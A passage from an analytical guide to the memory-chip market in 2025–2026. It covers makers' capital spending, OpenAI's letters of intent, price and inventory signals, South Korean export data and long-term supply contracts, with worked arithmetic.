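| Micron (fiscal years to about the end of August) | $11.0bn | $13.5bn | $13.8bn | over $25bn | over $50bn |
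| Other makers | $7.2bn | $7.3bn | – | – | – |
| Total | $53.7bn | $61.3bn | – | – | – |

The two halves of the table are not directly comparable, but TrendForce's forecast for 2026 was almost certainly too low. *Oversupply to overdrive* (Van Gerven, 2026) reported in February that memory makers, at first reluctant to expand, were now increasing their spending. In March Micron raised its fiscal 2026 budget by $5 billion, to more than $25 billion. In October Samsung put its 2026 spending at 84.4 trillion won, 60 per cent more than in 2025 (Bao, 2026, *三星电子Q3营收再创新高，季度营业利润首次破百万亿韩元*).

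About 76.8 trillion won of Samsung's total is for chips, or $55 billion at 1,400 won to the dollar, close to the 2025 average. That is nearly three times TrendForce's figure for Samsung. But Samsung's figure also covers NAND and its business of making processors for other companies, which includes a new fab in Texas, so the increase in DRAM spending is smaller than the difference between the two figures.

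Samsung had invested 52.8 trillion won in chips by the end of September, an average of 17.6 trillion a quarter, and would have to spend another 24 trillion in the last three months of the year to reach its target. A shortfall would probably mean that deliveries or building work had slipped into 2027, so analysts should check each announced budget against the cash-flow statement that follows.

Edaily's *내년 투자 규모 확대…투자 단계적 집행* (2026) reports that SK Hynix plans to increase its investment considerably in 2027, in stages and subject to demand and profitability. According to Bloomberg, Micron said in March that its spending in fiscal 2027 would rise by more than $10 billion, which implied a total of at least $35 billion. Bao's *美光电话会* (2026) reports that by 30 September Micron expected to spend about $25 billion in the first half of that fiscal year and more in the second, which raised the total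 by over 40 per cent. By December, analysts expected about $55 billion for the full year.

Micron's capital spending is set to double, but its spending on machines is set to grow more slowly. Construction took about a third of the fiscal 2026 budget and will take nearly half of the next one. If the totals are $25 billion and $50 billion, construction spending roughly triples, from $8 billion to $25 billion, while other spending rises by about half, from $17 billion to $25 billion. The increase in other spending is the better guide to supply in the next year or two, because the extra construction mostly lets Micron expand later. CFi.CN reports that much of the construction increase is for clean rooms that will open at the end of 2028 or afterwards.

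TrendForce's budget forecast was too low, but it correctly argued that extra spending would hardly affect bit supply in 2026 because the makers had too little clean-room space, and that Micron would have to wait for its ID1 fab. SK Hynix's October outlook suggests that the DRAM market will grow by a mid-20s percentage in 2026, far less than the increase in Samsung's budget.

### Why record spending can look modest

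The makers' capital spending seems restrained relative to their revenue. Micron spent $13.8 billion in fiscal 2025, about 37 per cent of its revenue of $37.4 billion. The next year its spending nearly doubled, but revenue rose to $133.2 billion, so the share fell to about 19 per cent. Micron forecast revenue of $61.5 billion for the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Four such quarters would bring in $246 billion, and a capital budget of $50 billion would be about 20 per cent of that.

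For the quarter to May 2026, Micron reported net capital spending of $7.1 billion, but it paid $7.8 billion for property, plant and equipment. The net figure subtracts government incentives and some other receipts, which lowers capital intensity from 19 to 17 per cent. The gross figure is better for forecasting supply, because a machine produces the same number of chips whoever pays for it.

Prices matter far more. Samsung invested 52.8 trillion won in chips in the first nine months of 2026 and earned chip revenue of 356.3 trillion, a capital intensity of 15 per cent. But Park reports that its average memory price was about 3.7 times as high as in 2025. At 2025 prices, its memory revenue would have been about 91 trillion won instead of 336 trillion. With another 20 trillion from other chips, revenue would have totalled 111 trillion, and the same investment would have been 48 per cent of it.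 This overstates the effect somewhat, since part of the rise in the average price came from selling more expensive products, but higher prices still explain most of the apparent restraint.

SK Hynix's ratio is probably low as well. It earned 236.5 trillion won in the first nine months of 2026, according to Kwon and Park, and would earn about 341 trillion over the year if the fourth quarter merely matched the third. Even if it spent twice what TrendForce estimated for its DRAM business, that would be about 17 per cent of the full-year total.

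A low ratio does show that the makers can pay for their fabs without borrowing and are not putting all their profits into new ones. SK Hynix (2026) made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, and it plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for the year. *Memory Chipmakers Aren't Spending Too Much—They're Spending Too Little* (Global Semi Research, 2026) argues that fears of another glut are misplaced, partly because the industry has become more disciplined.

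Capital intensity is a poor warning of a surplus because it rises sharply only after prices have fallen. If Micron kept to a $50 billion budget and its revenue dropped from $246 billion to $123 billion, its capital intensity would double to 41 per cent without any new decision to build, and the fabs would already exist by then. Wafer starts, clean-room space and spending on machines avoid this problem because they don't depend on memory prices.

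### The OpenAI letters of intent

On 1 October 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, signed letters of intent for Samsung and SK Hynix to supply memory for Stargate, its data-centre programme. The announcement by OpenAI (2025) said the two makers planned to expand production, with a target of 900,000 DRAM wafer starts a month. It included no price, delivery schedule or obligation to buy. DIGITIMES reported that both makers confirmed the figure, which it described as a long-term supply of up to 900,000 wafers.

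TrendForce's *OpenAI's Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* relayed an estimate that OpenAI's request for 900,000 wafers a month could equal 40 per cent of the world's DRAM output. It put SK Hynix's HBM capacity at about 160,000 wafers a month. Shares in Samsung and SK Hynix rose to their highest in years, according to The Edge Singapore. Burch cites estimates that in February 2026 the two companies could start about 1.3 million wafers a month. OpenAI's figure was nearly 70 per cent of that, though a South Korean presidential adviser, Kim Yong-beom, had said the request was for 2029.

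Simple arithmetic would have raised doubts at the time. With 500 dies per wafer, a combined yield of 60 per cent and 96 dies per accelerator, 900,000 wafers a month would supply HBM for about 34 million Rubins a year. The estimated HBM demand for all of 2026 was equivalent to 15 million accelerators, less than half as many. Some of the wafers would have gone to ordinary DRAM, but 900,000 a month still made sense only as an upper limit several years away.

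Burch drew a different conclusion from the mismatch, suggesting that OpenAI might be buying up memory to stop people from running AI models on their own devices. She estimates that a 10-gigawatt Stargate would need about 3 million wafers in total, while she says OpenAI had contracted for 10.8 million a year. (Her inputs, 3 million boards at half a wafer each, give 1.5 million.) But her argument treats the letters as purchases, and if OpenAI had not agreed to buy the wafers, there was no surplus to explain.

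Memory makers' budgets barely reflected the letters at first. Six weeks after the signing, TrendForce expected DRAM spending in 2026 to rise by only 11 per cent at Samsung and 17 per cent at SK Hynix. If each fab starts 100,000 wafers a month, starting 900,000 would take nine fabs. On CSIS's figures, they would cost $135–180 billion, more than two years of the whole industry's DRAM spending at the 2026 rate. The budgets grew later, but by then memory prices and profits had soared and customers were signing firmer contracts, so the letters probably caused little of the increase.

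The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* argues that the letters nonetheless changed makers' priorities and prices across the industry, and links them to Micron's withdrawal from consumer memory. The letters may well have encouraged other buyers to rush for supply. But Burch dates the first price increases to September 2025, before the signing, and Micron attributed its withdrawal to growth in data-centre demand generally.

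A year later, the letters had led to some business, but no publicly known deal on the original scale. Samsung reportedly supplies HBM4 for Jalapeño, an accelerator that OpenAI developed with the chip designer Broadcom and unveiled in June 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *OpenAI自研AI芯片再进一步！与三星合作扩大*). Samsung declined to confirm details about customers. At the end of October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to South Korea and met about 50 Samsung executives and the chairman of SK Group. Jie (2026), in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, lists securing enough memory among OpenAI's main challenges and describes the 900,000 wafers as "a production target, not a binding order". TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reported that neither maker announced a new memory deal after the visit.

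OpenAI may have supply contracts that it has not disclosed, but a company with a firm claim on 40 per cent of the world's DRAM would have been unlikely to run short of it. By then Samsung had sold all its HBM for 2027, and SK Hynix had signed long-term agreements, backed by deposits, with 14 customers. In October 2025, an analyst would have been badly wrong to add 900,000 wafers a month to a demand forecast, and also wrong to add them to a supply forecast.

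### Checking plans against equipment orders

Memory makers can announce a fab years before they equip it, but to equip it they must place orders with machine suppliers and usually pay deposits. The suppliers' order books therefore help show which plans are going ahead. The main suppliers include Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States, Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands. ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip.

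SK Hynix committed more than $8 billion to EUV equipment in early 2026, according to Global Semi Research. At $200–250 million each, that would buy about 32 to 40 machines. The order equals nearly 40 per cent of what TrendForce had expected SK Hynix to spend on DRAM in all of 2026, though deliveries will probably stretch over more than one year. The order is much stronger evidence of expansion than a letter of intent, but it doesn't show how many wafers SK Hynix will add, because makers need EUV machines for node migration as well as for new fabs. Orders for bonding machines would point to HBM, while a broad increase across all types of equipment, along with new clean-room space, would point to more wafers.

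Suppliers' own investment provides another clue. The trade magazine Bits&Chips reported in October 2026 that ASML was considering expanding capacity beyond its existing plans. A supplier would be unlikely to do this for orders it expected to disappear within a year, although chipmakers can double-order scarce machines just as their customers double-order memory. ASML's orders have also become harder to track because it stopped publishing quarterly bookings in 2026. Sales figures are easier to find, but suppliers generally record sales around delivery, several months after the order.

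SEMI, the trade association for chip-equipment and materials companies, combines much of this information. It collects sales figures from equipment suppliers, tracks individual fabs and forecasts equipment spending for memory and other chips. An analyst can add up the memory makers' announced budgets, subtract construction and compare the growth of the remainder with SEMI's forecast for memory equipment. If the budgets grow much faster, the makers may be behind schedule or may not have ordered some of the machines they announced. This check is only partly independent because SEMI's forecasts also rely on the makers' announcements, so its record of past sales is more useful.

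If construction takes nearly half of Micron's fiscal 2027 budget, as the company plans, its spending on machines should rise by roughly half, or by about two-thirds if the total budget reaches the $55 billion that analysts expect. A much larger increase would mean that Micron was installing machines in its new clean rooms sooner than it had told investors, and that more memory would reach the market in 2028.

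## Reading memory prices, stocks and export figures

Analysts follow memory prices, stocks and export figures because they show a change in supply and demand much sooner than factory plans do. A new fab takes years to affect the market, but buyers and sellers reset memory prices every day. The leads in the table are rough because they vary from cycle to cycle.

| Measure | Source and frequency | Usual lead | Main way it misleads |
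|---|---|---|---|
| Spot price | DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price service, every trading day | Weeks to a few months ahead of contract prices | Few chips change hands at this price, and none of them are HBM |
| Contract price | TrendForce, monthly or quarterly | None, as it moves with makers' revenue | Price caps in long-term agreements hold it down |
| Growth of the contract price | Calculated from contract prices | Can peak several quarters before the price does | Can slow while a shortage continues |
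| Weeks of inventory | Makers' accounts, quarterly; research firms' reports on customers, irregularly | Little or none | Chips can pile up at customers instead |
| Sufficiency ratio | TrendForce, a few times a year | Up to about 18 months, as it is a forecast | It is a small difference between two large estimates |
| South Korean chip exports | Customs service around the 11th and 21st, trade ministry on the 1st | None, but they come out one to three months before makers' results | They measure dollars, so higher prices look like higher volume |

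### Contract and spot prices

Large buyers agree on contract prices with the memory makers in advance. Smaller manufacturers, traders and the firms that assemble chips into memory modules buy on the spot market. Most chips go to contract customers, so a small change in the remaining supply can move the spot price a lot. When the spot price is well above the contract price, makers have a good argument for charging more at the next negotiation. When it is below the contract price, customers can threaten to buy elsewhere.

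Spot prices rose first in the current shortage. Hutcheson dates the surge in the spot price per bit to May 2025, when growth in the average selling price of all DRAM had been slowing since 2024. The first price increases that Burch reports came about four months later. Contract prices for server DRAM rose 64 per cent in the second half of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026).

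The gap between spot and contract prices is easy to miscalculate because the two figures are often from different dates. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, the current standard type, cost $60.33 on the spot market on 27 November 2026, according to Kwon (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* gives its September contract price as $48, which implies a spot premium of 26 per cent. But TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 10 to 15 per cent in the fourth quarter. That would put the contract price at $53 to $55 and reduce the premium to between 9 and 14 per cent.

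An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, an older type, sold for $42.71 on the spot market in late November, 55 per cent above the October contract price of $27.50. Much of this premium has little to do with AI. Park (2026) explains in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have moved production to more advanced chips, leaving the older ones scarce. Taiwanese makers have profited from the shortage, and Nanya's DRAM revenue rose by 60 per cent in one quarter.

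A weak spot market does not always signal a downturn. In June 2026, Read's *Memory Spot Price Update* relayed a TrendForce report that trading was subdued and buyers were refusing to follow higher quotes, but contract prices kept rising through the autumn. Both DRAM spot prices fell by just under 1 per cent in late November, which is too little to mean much by itself.

Neither price tracks HBM directly. HBM4 is sold under yearly contracts, and its price stayed the same from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's figures. Ordinary DRAM prices are still relevant to AI because DRAM and HBM are made from the same limited supply of wafers.

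Contract prices have also become a weaker guide to scarcity. Park reports that price caps in long-term agreements now apply to about half of all DRAM purchases. Suppose capped and uncapped prices start at the same level, and the caps limit one half to a 5 per cent rise in a quarter. If the average price rises by 12.5 per cent, buyers in the uncapped half are paying 20 per cent more.

### When price growth slows

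According to TrendForce, contract prices for server DDR5 rose by 93–98 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 53–58 per cent in the second. In August it estimated a rise of 13–18 per cent for the third quarter and forecast 3–8 per cent for the fourth. Using the middle of each range, a module that cost $100 at the end of 2025 would cost $196, $304, $351 and $370 in successive quarters. The largest percentage increase came in the first quarter and the largest dollar increase in the second, and TrendForce expected prices to keep rising in the fourth.

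Price growth has to slow before prices can fall, but slower growth is a poor warning of a fall because no price can keep doubling every quarter. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) attributes part of the slowdown to the size of the earlier increases. PC and phone makers were also struggling to pay. TrendForce expects smaller increases through 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

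In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, Han (2026) reports that the shortage was worsening in October even as price growth slowed sharply. Industry sources told Han that DRAM supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30 to 50 per cent over the next two or three quarters. They were probably describing the supply left for smaller buyers after the makers had served customers with long-term agreements, rather than total output, since SK Hynix expected its own shipments to rise in the fourth quarter.

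An analyst can tell the two kinds of slowdown apart by checking whether memory is becoming easier to buy. If price caps are responsible, customers will still be short of chips and spot prices will stay above contract prices. If demand is weakening, spot prices will fall towards or below contract prices, and unsold chips will accumulate.

NAND had begun to look like the second case by November. TechRadar reports that the contract price of a benchmark NAND chip stayed flat in October after rising for 21 months in a row. According to Kwon, the spot price of a NAND wafer on 23 November was 3.2 per cent below the previous reading, while Chinese cloud companies were cutting orders and China's YMTC was producing more.

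### Weeks of inventory

Weeks of inventory is the stock on hand divided by average weekly shipments. Hutcheson reports that the industry had 31 weeks of memory inventory in the first quarter of 2023. This surplus could have supplied customers for seven months with every fab shut. Conditions were back to normal by 2024.

Stocks, measured in weeks of shipments, can reach such a level quickly because makers keep producing as orders fall, so the stock rises while shipments drop. For example, a hypothetical maker produces and sells one unit a week and holds eight weeks of stock. If customers cut their purchases by 40 per cent, it adds 0.4 units a week and has 13.2 units after a quarter. At the new sales rate of 0.6 units a week, that is 22 weeks of inventory. The stock has grown by 65 per cent, but the number of weeks has almost tripled. If orders then recovered fully, the figure would fall to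 about 13 weeks before the maker had sold any of the excess.

Outsiders can calculate how many weeks of inventory a maker holds by dividing the inventory in its accounts by its weekly cost of goods sold. Dividing by revenue distorts the result, because accounts value inventory at cost. In the quarter to May 2026, Micron's revenue was 6.5 times its cost of goods sold, so using revenue would make 13 weeks of inventory look like two. A maker has to write down inventory that it can sell only below cost, which lowers its recorded inventory even though it holds as many chips as before.

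### Stocks held by customers

A maker's inventory can stay very low while its customers build up their own. Suppose a customer uses 100 units a quarter and normally keeps four weeks of stock. In a shortage it decides to keep twelve, so it needs about 62 extra units. If it spreads the purchase over two quarters, it orders 131 units in each. When it later decides four weeks is enough again and runs down the extra stock over two quarters, it orders 69 in each. Orders fall by almost half, although the customer has used 100 units a quarter throughout. If the customer has also double-ordered, it may cancel some of the 131 units before the maker ships them.

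Evertiq reports that PC makers were buying aggressively in autumn 2026 because they expected tight supply in 2027, so their purchases overstated how much memory they were using. Smartphone makers, by contrast, were living largely off existing stocks of storage chips and buying only the minimum needed to stay on good terms with suppliers, so their purchases understated their use.

Chinese cloud companies had too much memory for the accelerators they could get. Kwon (2026) reports in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* that these companies began cutting their 2027 orders for data-centre solid-state drives in mid-quarter, citing a GPU shortage and the burden of their inventories. The cuts were larger than the extra orders from North American companies. Some of the Chinese companies also cut orders for server DRAM that their long-term agreements did not cover, but North American buyers quickly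 took those chips.

Memory inside finished hardware is even harder to count. A server waiting for a building or a power connection contains DRAM, NAND and often HBM that memory makers recorded as sold months earlier. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, warned in November that delays in starting up data centres could leave the AI industry needing hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital. Much of that money would presumably be tied up in idle hardware. Nobody publishes regular counts of this hardware, so analysts have to look for indirect evidence, such as cloud companies delaying deliveries or reselling components.

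### TrendForce's sufficiency ratio

TrendForce's sufficiency ratio compares the industry's bit supply with demand. A ratio of −2 per cent means that supply falls 2 per cent short of demand. In July 2026 TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) put the DRAM ratio for the year at about −1 to −2 per cent. It forecast that in 2027 the DRAM gap would widen and the NAND ratio would turn positive.

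A shortfall of 1 or 2 per cent looks far too small to explain why the price nearly quadrupled, especially when customers were asking SK Hynix for more than twice what it could supply. Those requests probably include some double ordering, but the shortfall figure presumably leaves out people who gave up buying because of the price. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20 per cent, according to TechRadar. If those devices still used 40 of every 100 bits after the fall, they would have used 50 before it, assuming the memory in each device stayed the same. Adding those 10 bits to the shortfall would put the shortage at the old prices above 10 per cent.

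The ratio's sign is also uncertain when it is close to zero. If supply is 98.5 units and estimated demand is 100, the market appears short by 1.5 per cent, but if TrendForce has overestimated demand by only 2 units, there is a small surplus. Changes in the ratio from one forecast to the next are therefore more informative than its exact level. In November TrendForce moved further towards a NAND surplus, forecasting oversupply and falling prices, but this adds little independent evidence because the firm was updating its own estimates.

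### South Korea's export figures

Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's memory in South Korea, which reports its exports unusually fast. On 11 November 2026 the Korea Customs Service published figures for the first ten days of the month. Total exports were $33.5 billion, of which semiconductors made up 49.7 per cent, or about $16.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Sets First 10-Day November Export Record as Chip Shipments Surge* (2026). By 20 November chip exports for the month had reached $38.47 billion, 294 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports more than double in 1st 20 days of November* (2026).

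The number of working days affects these comparisons. The Xinhua figures imply 16 working days in the first 20 days of November 2026 and about 15.5 a year earlier. Adjusting for the difference lowers the growth in chip exports from 294 to about 282 per cent. That matters little when growth is this high, but in an ordinary year an extra working day or two can turn a fall into a rise, particularly in the ten-day figures and when holidays move between months.

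Chip exports for all of November were $62.98 billion. The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026) gives the annual increase as 259 per cent, while Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026) gives 264.9 per cent, presumably because the two use different versions of the November 2025 figure.

Either rate is well below the 294 per cent for the first 20 days, even though chip exports rose from about $2.4 billion per working day in that period to $3.5 billion in the rest of November. Growth slowed because exports had risen even more steeply at the end of November 2025. An analyst should compare the first 20 days of November with the first 20 days of October or of the previous November, and never with a full month.

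The figures also include chips other than memory, and they omit Micron's output and what the Korean makers produce in China. Solid-state drives appear under computer exports, which rose by 410 per cent to $7.13 billion. HBM counts as an export when it leaves the country for packaging, weeks before the finished accelerator is sold.

Most importantly, the export figures are in dollars, so they reflect prices as well as volume. South Korea's chip exports in November were about 3.6 times as high as a year earlier. If average prices had tripled, volume would have risen by about 20 per cent. If prices had risen by the same factor as exports, volume would not have risen at all.

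### Separating price from volume

Revenue equals the number of bits sold multiplied by the average price per bit, so the changes in revenue and bits sold determine the change in price. In May, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* forecast that DRAM revenue would rise by 303 per cent in 2026, to $618.7 billion, or 4.03 times its 2025 level. If the number of bits sold rises by 20 per cent, the average price must reach about 3.4 times its 2025 level (4.03 ÷ 1.20).

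The 20 per cent growth in bits is an assumption. At 25 per cent, which is closer to SK Hynix's outlook, the price multiple would be 3.2, and the conclusion would be the same. With 20 per cent more bits and no change in price, revenue would have risen from $154 billion to $184 billion. Higher prices account for the other $434 billion of the forecast.

TrendForce has since raised its estimate for 2026. Its November forecast puts 2027 revenue at $1,153 billion for DRAM, up 69 per cent, and $419.3 billion for NAND, up 29 per cent, according to ifeng's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Those growth rates imply 2026 revenue of $682 billion for DRAM and $325 billion for NAND. Unless bit growth was also much higher than expected, nearly all the increase in the DRAM estimate since May comes from higher prices.

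Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, from Counterpoint Research, another market-research firm, reports that third-quarter NAND revenue rose by around 400 per cent from a year earlier, while the number of bits sold rose by 14 per cent. The average price per bit was therefore about 4.4 times as high.

Revenue and shipment growth can be used to estimate a price change only if they cover the same period. TechRadar reports a 369 per cent rise in DRAM revenue alongside a 4 per cent rise in shipments. TMTPost's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* shows that the revenue growth is over a year and the shipment growth over a quarter, so combining them would wrongly give a price 4.5 times as high. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) gives the quarterly revenue growth. Dividing 1.245 by 1.04 gives a price rise of about 20 per cent in the quarter.

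An average price can also rise because customers buy more expensive products. Choi reports that SK Hynix's average NAND price rose by a little over 20 per cent in the third quarter as its sales shifted towards data-centre drives, while the number of bits it sold hardly changed. YMTC sold 16 per cent of the world's NAND bits but earned only 13 per cent of the revenue because it sells few drives for servers. A shift towards more expensive products may mean more AI hardware, but analysts can measure pure price changes by following the contract price of one unchanged product.

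Revenue shares can mislead for the same reason. Counterpoint found that HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter, even though HBM revenue nearly doubled, because ordinary DRAM prices had risen faster. Someone using that share to track AI demand would have seen a decline during a boom.

### Memory's share of cloud companies' spending

Rising memory prices now make cloud companies' capital spending a poor measure of how much AI computing they are adding, though investors often use it as one. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast that the major cloud companies' capital spending would rise by 98 per cent in 2026 and another 50 per cent in 2027, with memory accounting for 47 per cent of that spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. The table converts those forecasts into an index.

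| Cloud companies' capital spending (total in 2025 = 100) | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |
| Total | 198 | 297 |

On these figures, the total budget rises by half in 2027, and memory accounts for more than the whole increase. Spending on processors, networks, buildings and power falls by 9 per cent.

Suppose that in 2025 a server and its share of the building cost $100,000, including $20,000 for memory. If memory prices rise to 3.4 times that level in 2026 and nothing else changes, the same server costs $148,000, and a budget that has grown by 98 per cent buys only 34 per cent more servers. Memory then makes up 46 per cent of the cost, almost exactly the share TrendForce gives, so the assumed $20,000 is probably close. TrendForce expects worldwide server shipments to grow by 17 per cent in 2026. That count includes other buyers and treats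 a cheap server the same as an expensive AI one, but it also suggests that the number of servers is growing far more slowly than budgets.

Total memory revenue provides a check on TrendForce's shares. If the cloud companies spent between $400 billion and $500 billion in 2025, their memory bill would be $370–465 billion in 2026, or 37 to 46 per cent of the roughly $1,007 billion in total memory sales implied by TrendForce's November figures. This is plausible because TrendForce estimates that HBM and server modules will account for 51 per cent of DRAM bits in 2026, and cloud companies buy a large part of both.

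The 2027 share is harder to believe. The same assumption gives a memory bill of $810 billion to $1,010 billion, or 51 to 64 per cent of forecast memory revenue. TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by 27 per cent in bits, only slightly faster than the 20-odd per cent Micron expects for the whole industry. The cloud companies' share of revenue would therefore have to rise mainly because they paid higher prices than other buyers. HBM could account for some of that rise, since TrendForce forecasts that its price will increase by 70 to 140 per cent in 2027.

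The forecast also fits poorly with TrendForce's expectation that server shipments will grow faster in 2027 than in 2026. If cloud companies' server purchases grew by even 17 per cent while their spending on everything except memory fell by 9 per cent, the cost of each server apart from its memory would have to fall by more than a fifth. Evertiq points out that expensive memory gives Nvidia a better excuse to raise its prices, which would push that cost up. In November TrendForce also cut its revenue forecasts for 2027 because some cloud companies had reduced their orders. The 68 per cent figure is therefore probably too high, unless the companies end up spending much more than TrendForce expected in August.

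In May, TrendForce forecast that the nine largest cloud companies would raise their capital spending by 79 per cent in 2026. In August, it forecast a 98 per cent rise for the major companies. If the two groups are roughly the same, the difference is $76–95 billion on the assumed 2025 budgets. The implied estimate of 2026 memory revenue rose by $118 billion between May and November, so higher memory prices could explain most or all of the increase in the budgets.

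By July, some cloud companies were already spending more cash than they brought in, and TrendForce warned that memory's growing share of their budgets could affect their investment and memory purchases. If memory cost half as much in 2027 as TrendForce's August forecast implies, the cloud companies could cut their total capital spending by a third and still buy every machine they had planned.

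## Reading long-term supply contracts and claims of being sold out

Cloud companies' existing purchase commitments partly determine how far they can cut their memory purchases. A long-term agreement is stronger evidence of demand when the customer would owe more for backing out.

### What a contract commits each side to

Micron has described its terms in the most detail. On its June 2026 earnings call, transcribed as *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, it announced 16 agreements, of which four are with very large customers, three with medium-sized ones and the rest with smaller automotive firms. The automotive agreements generally run for three years and the others for five, to the end of 2030. All 16 together cover roughly 20 per cent of Micron's DRAM volume and a third of its NAND volume over that period.

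Micron has to supply an agreed volume each year, and the customer has to pay for it even if it no longer wants the chips (take-or-pay). In many of the large agreements, the two sides negotiate the price every quarter between a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling for existing products is generally the market price in the second quarter of 2026, while newer products, such as the next generation of HBM, cost extra. TrendForce's estimates put server DRAM about 22 per cent above its second-quarter price by the fourth quarter, so a customer paying the ceiling would pay about 18 per cent less than the market price. Customers have good reason to take their full volume at such prices, so only a fall in the market will test their commitment.

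Customers also put down deposits, which Micron expected to total $22 billion under the 16 agreements. S&P Global (2026) estimated that about $18 billion of this would be cash and $4 billion would be letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. Micron can spend the cash as it likes but has to return it, mostly in the second half of each contract, so the deposits are not advance payments for chips.

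According to Fortune (2026), customers who walk away do not get their money back. The terms Micron described to analysts are stricter. A customer has no right to cancel, and if it fails to buy, Micron can take money from the deposit and still pursue the customer for the rest.

### Ranking the forms of commitment

Companies use words such as "agreement" and "commitment" for very different promises. The table ranks the main kinds of promise from weakest to strongest evidence of demand.

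| Form | What the buyer owes if it no longer wants the memory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast or request | Nothing | Requests for more than twice SK Hynix's HBM supply |
| Letter of intent | Usually nothing | OpenAI's letters of October 2025 |
| Volume contract with an open price | The agreed volume, at whatever the market price is by then | A few of Micron's agreements |
| Take-or-pay contract with a floor price and a deposit | The agreed volume, at the floor price or more, with part of the money already in the maker's hands | Micron's largest agreements |
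| Prepaid purchase | Nothing more, since the buyer has already paid | – |

An open price weakens a contract because the buyer owes less when the market price falls. If a customer has agreed to buy 1,000 units and the price drops from $100 to $30 each, it owes $30,000 instead of $100,000. The contract is good evidence that the customer expected to need 1,000 units, but not that it would pay today's price for them.

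Accounting rules help outsiders identify the stronger contracts. Micron has to report its "remaining performance obligations", the minimum volumes that customers still have to buy multiplied by the minimum prices. This figure, which excludes contracts with open prices, was just over $5 billion at the end of May 2026, and large agreements signed after that took it to about $100 billion. By late November Micron had sold at least $150 billion of memory in advance, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026).

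New commitments are more informative than shipments under old ones. Buyers who no longer fear a shortage have little reason to sign for another five years, but deliveries under their existing contracts continue. New signings could therefore drop well before sales do.

### What SK Hynix has and has not sold

SK Hynix made several claims about demand on its earnings call of 28 October 2026, and only some of them rest on signed contracts.

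| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Long-term agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years | Signed contracts |
| More than half of 2027 and 2028 capacity covered | Signed contracts |
| DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029 | Signed contracts plus purchases still under negotiation |
| Requests at more than double supply | What customers have asked for |

*SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (Kwon, 2026) reports that SK hynix's 14 long-term contract customers include large cloud companies, and that some were already discussing terms longer than five years. The price follows the market within a range agreed with each customer. The contracts also include deposits, so that planned purchases turn into orders. In July, SK hynix had reported only about ten such customers.

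SK Hynix said the purchases under negotiation were based on customers' specific plans and very likely to go ahead. But *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* (Park, 2026) reports that the company also plans to keep long-term agreements at about their present share of capacity and use the rest flexibly as the market changes. Much of the output it calls sold out may therefore be covered only by shorter deals, which customers can decline to renew.

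In November, The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had sold out until 2029 through long-term contracts. That wording does not separate SK Hynix's contracts from its negotiations, and the same may be true for Samsung. The claim that Samsung has sold its HBM for 2027 is narrower and easier to believe, because HBM makers normally settle volumes a year ahead.

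Earlier claims of this kind have a mixed record. In October 2025 SK Hynix said its HBM, ordinary DRAM and NAND were all "virtually sold out" through 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). Prices then multiplied, so the claim described demand fairly. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025) reported that the company also said that month its HBM had been sold out since 2023. Yet the company made an operating loss of 1.8 trillion won in the third quarter of 2023, according to South China Morning Post's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit*. HBM was then too small a part of the business to make up for the slump in other memory.

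### Why requests at twice supply do not measure need

Double ordering inflates requests, especially when a buyer asks several suppliers at once. In this invented example, a buyer needs 120 units and can buy from three suppliers.

| | While the buyer fears a shortage | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Units the buyer needs | 120 | 120 |
| Units it requests from each maker | 80 | 40 |
| Total requests | 240 | 120 |
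| Units each maker can supply | 40 | 50 |
| Requests as a share of each maker's supply | 200% | 80% |

At first the three makers can supply exactly what the buyer needs, but each can truthfully report requests for twice its supply. An analyst who added up the requests would wrongly infer a shortage of 120 units. A year later each maker has raised its output by a quarter and the buyer has stopped padding its orders, so requests halve even though the buyer needs as much memory as before.

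Something similar happened during the pandemic. Patel and colleagues describe device makers, cloud companies and distributors placing years' worth of orders to secure supply, with double and triple ordering across the supply chain. These orders helped push prices to a peak in 2021.

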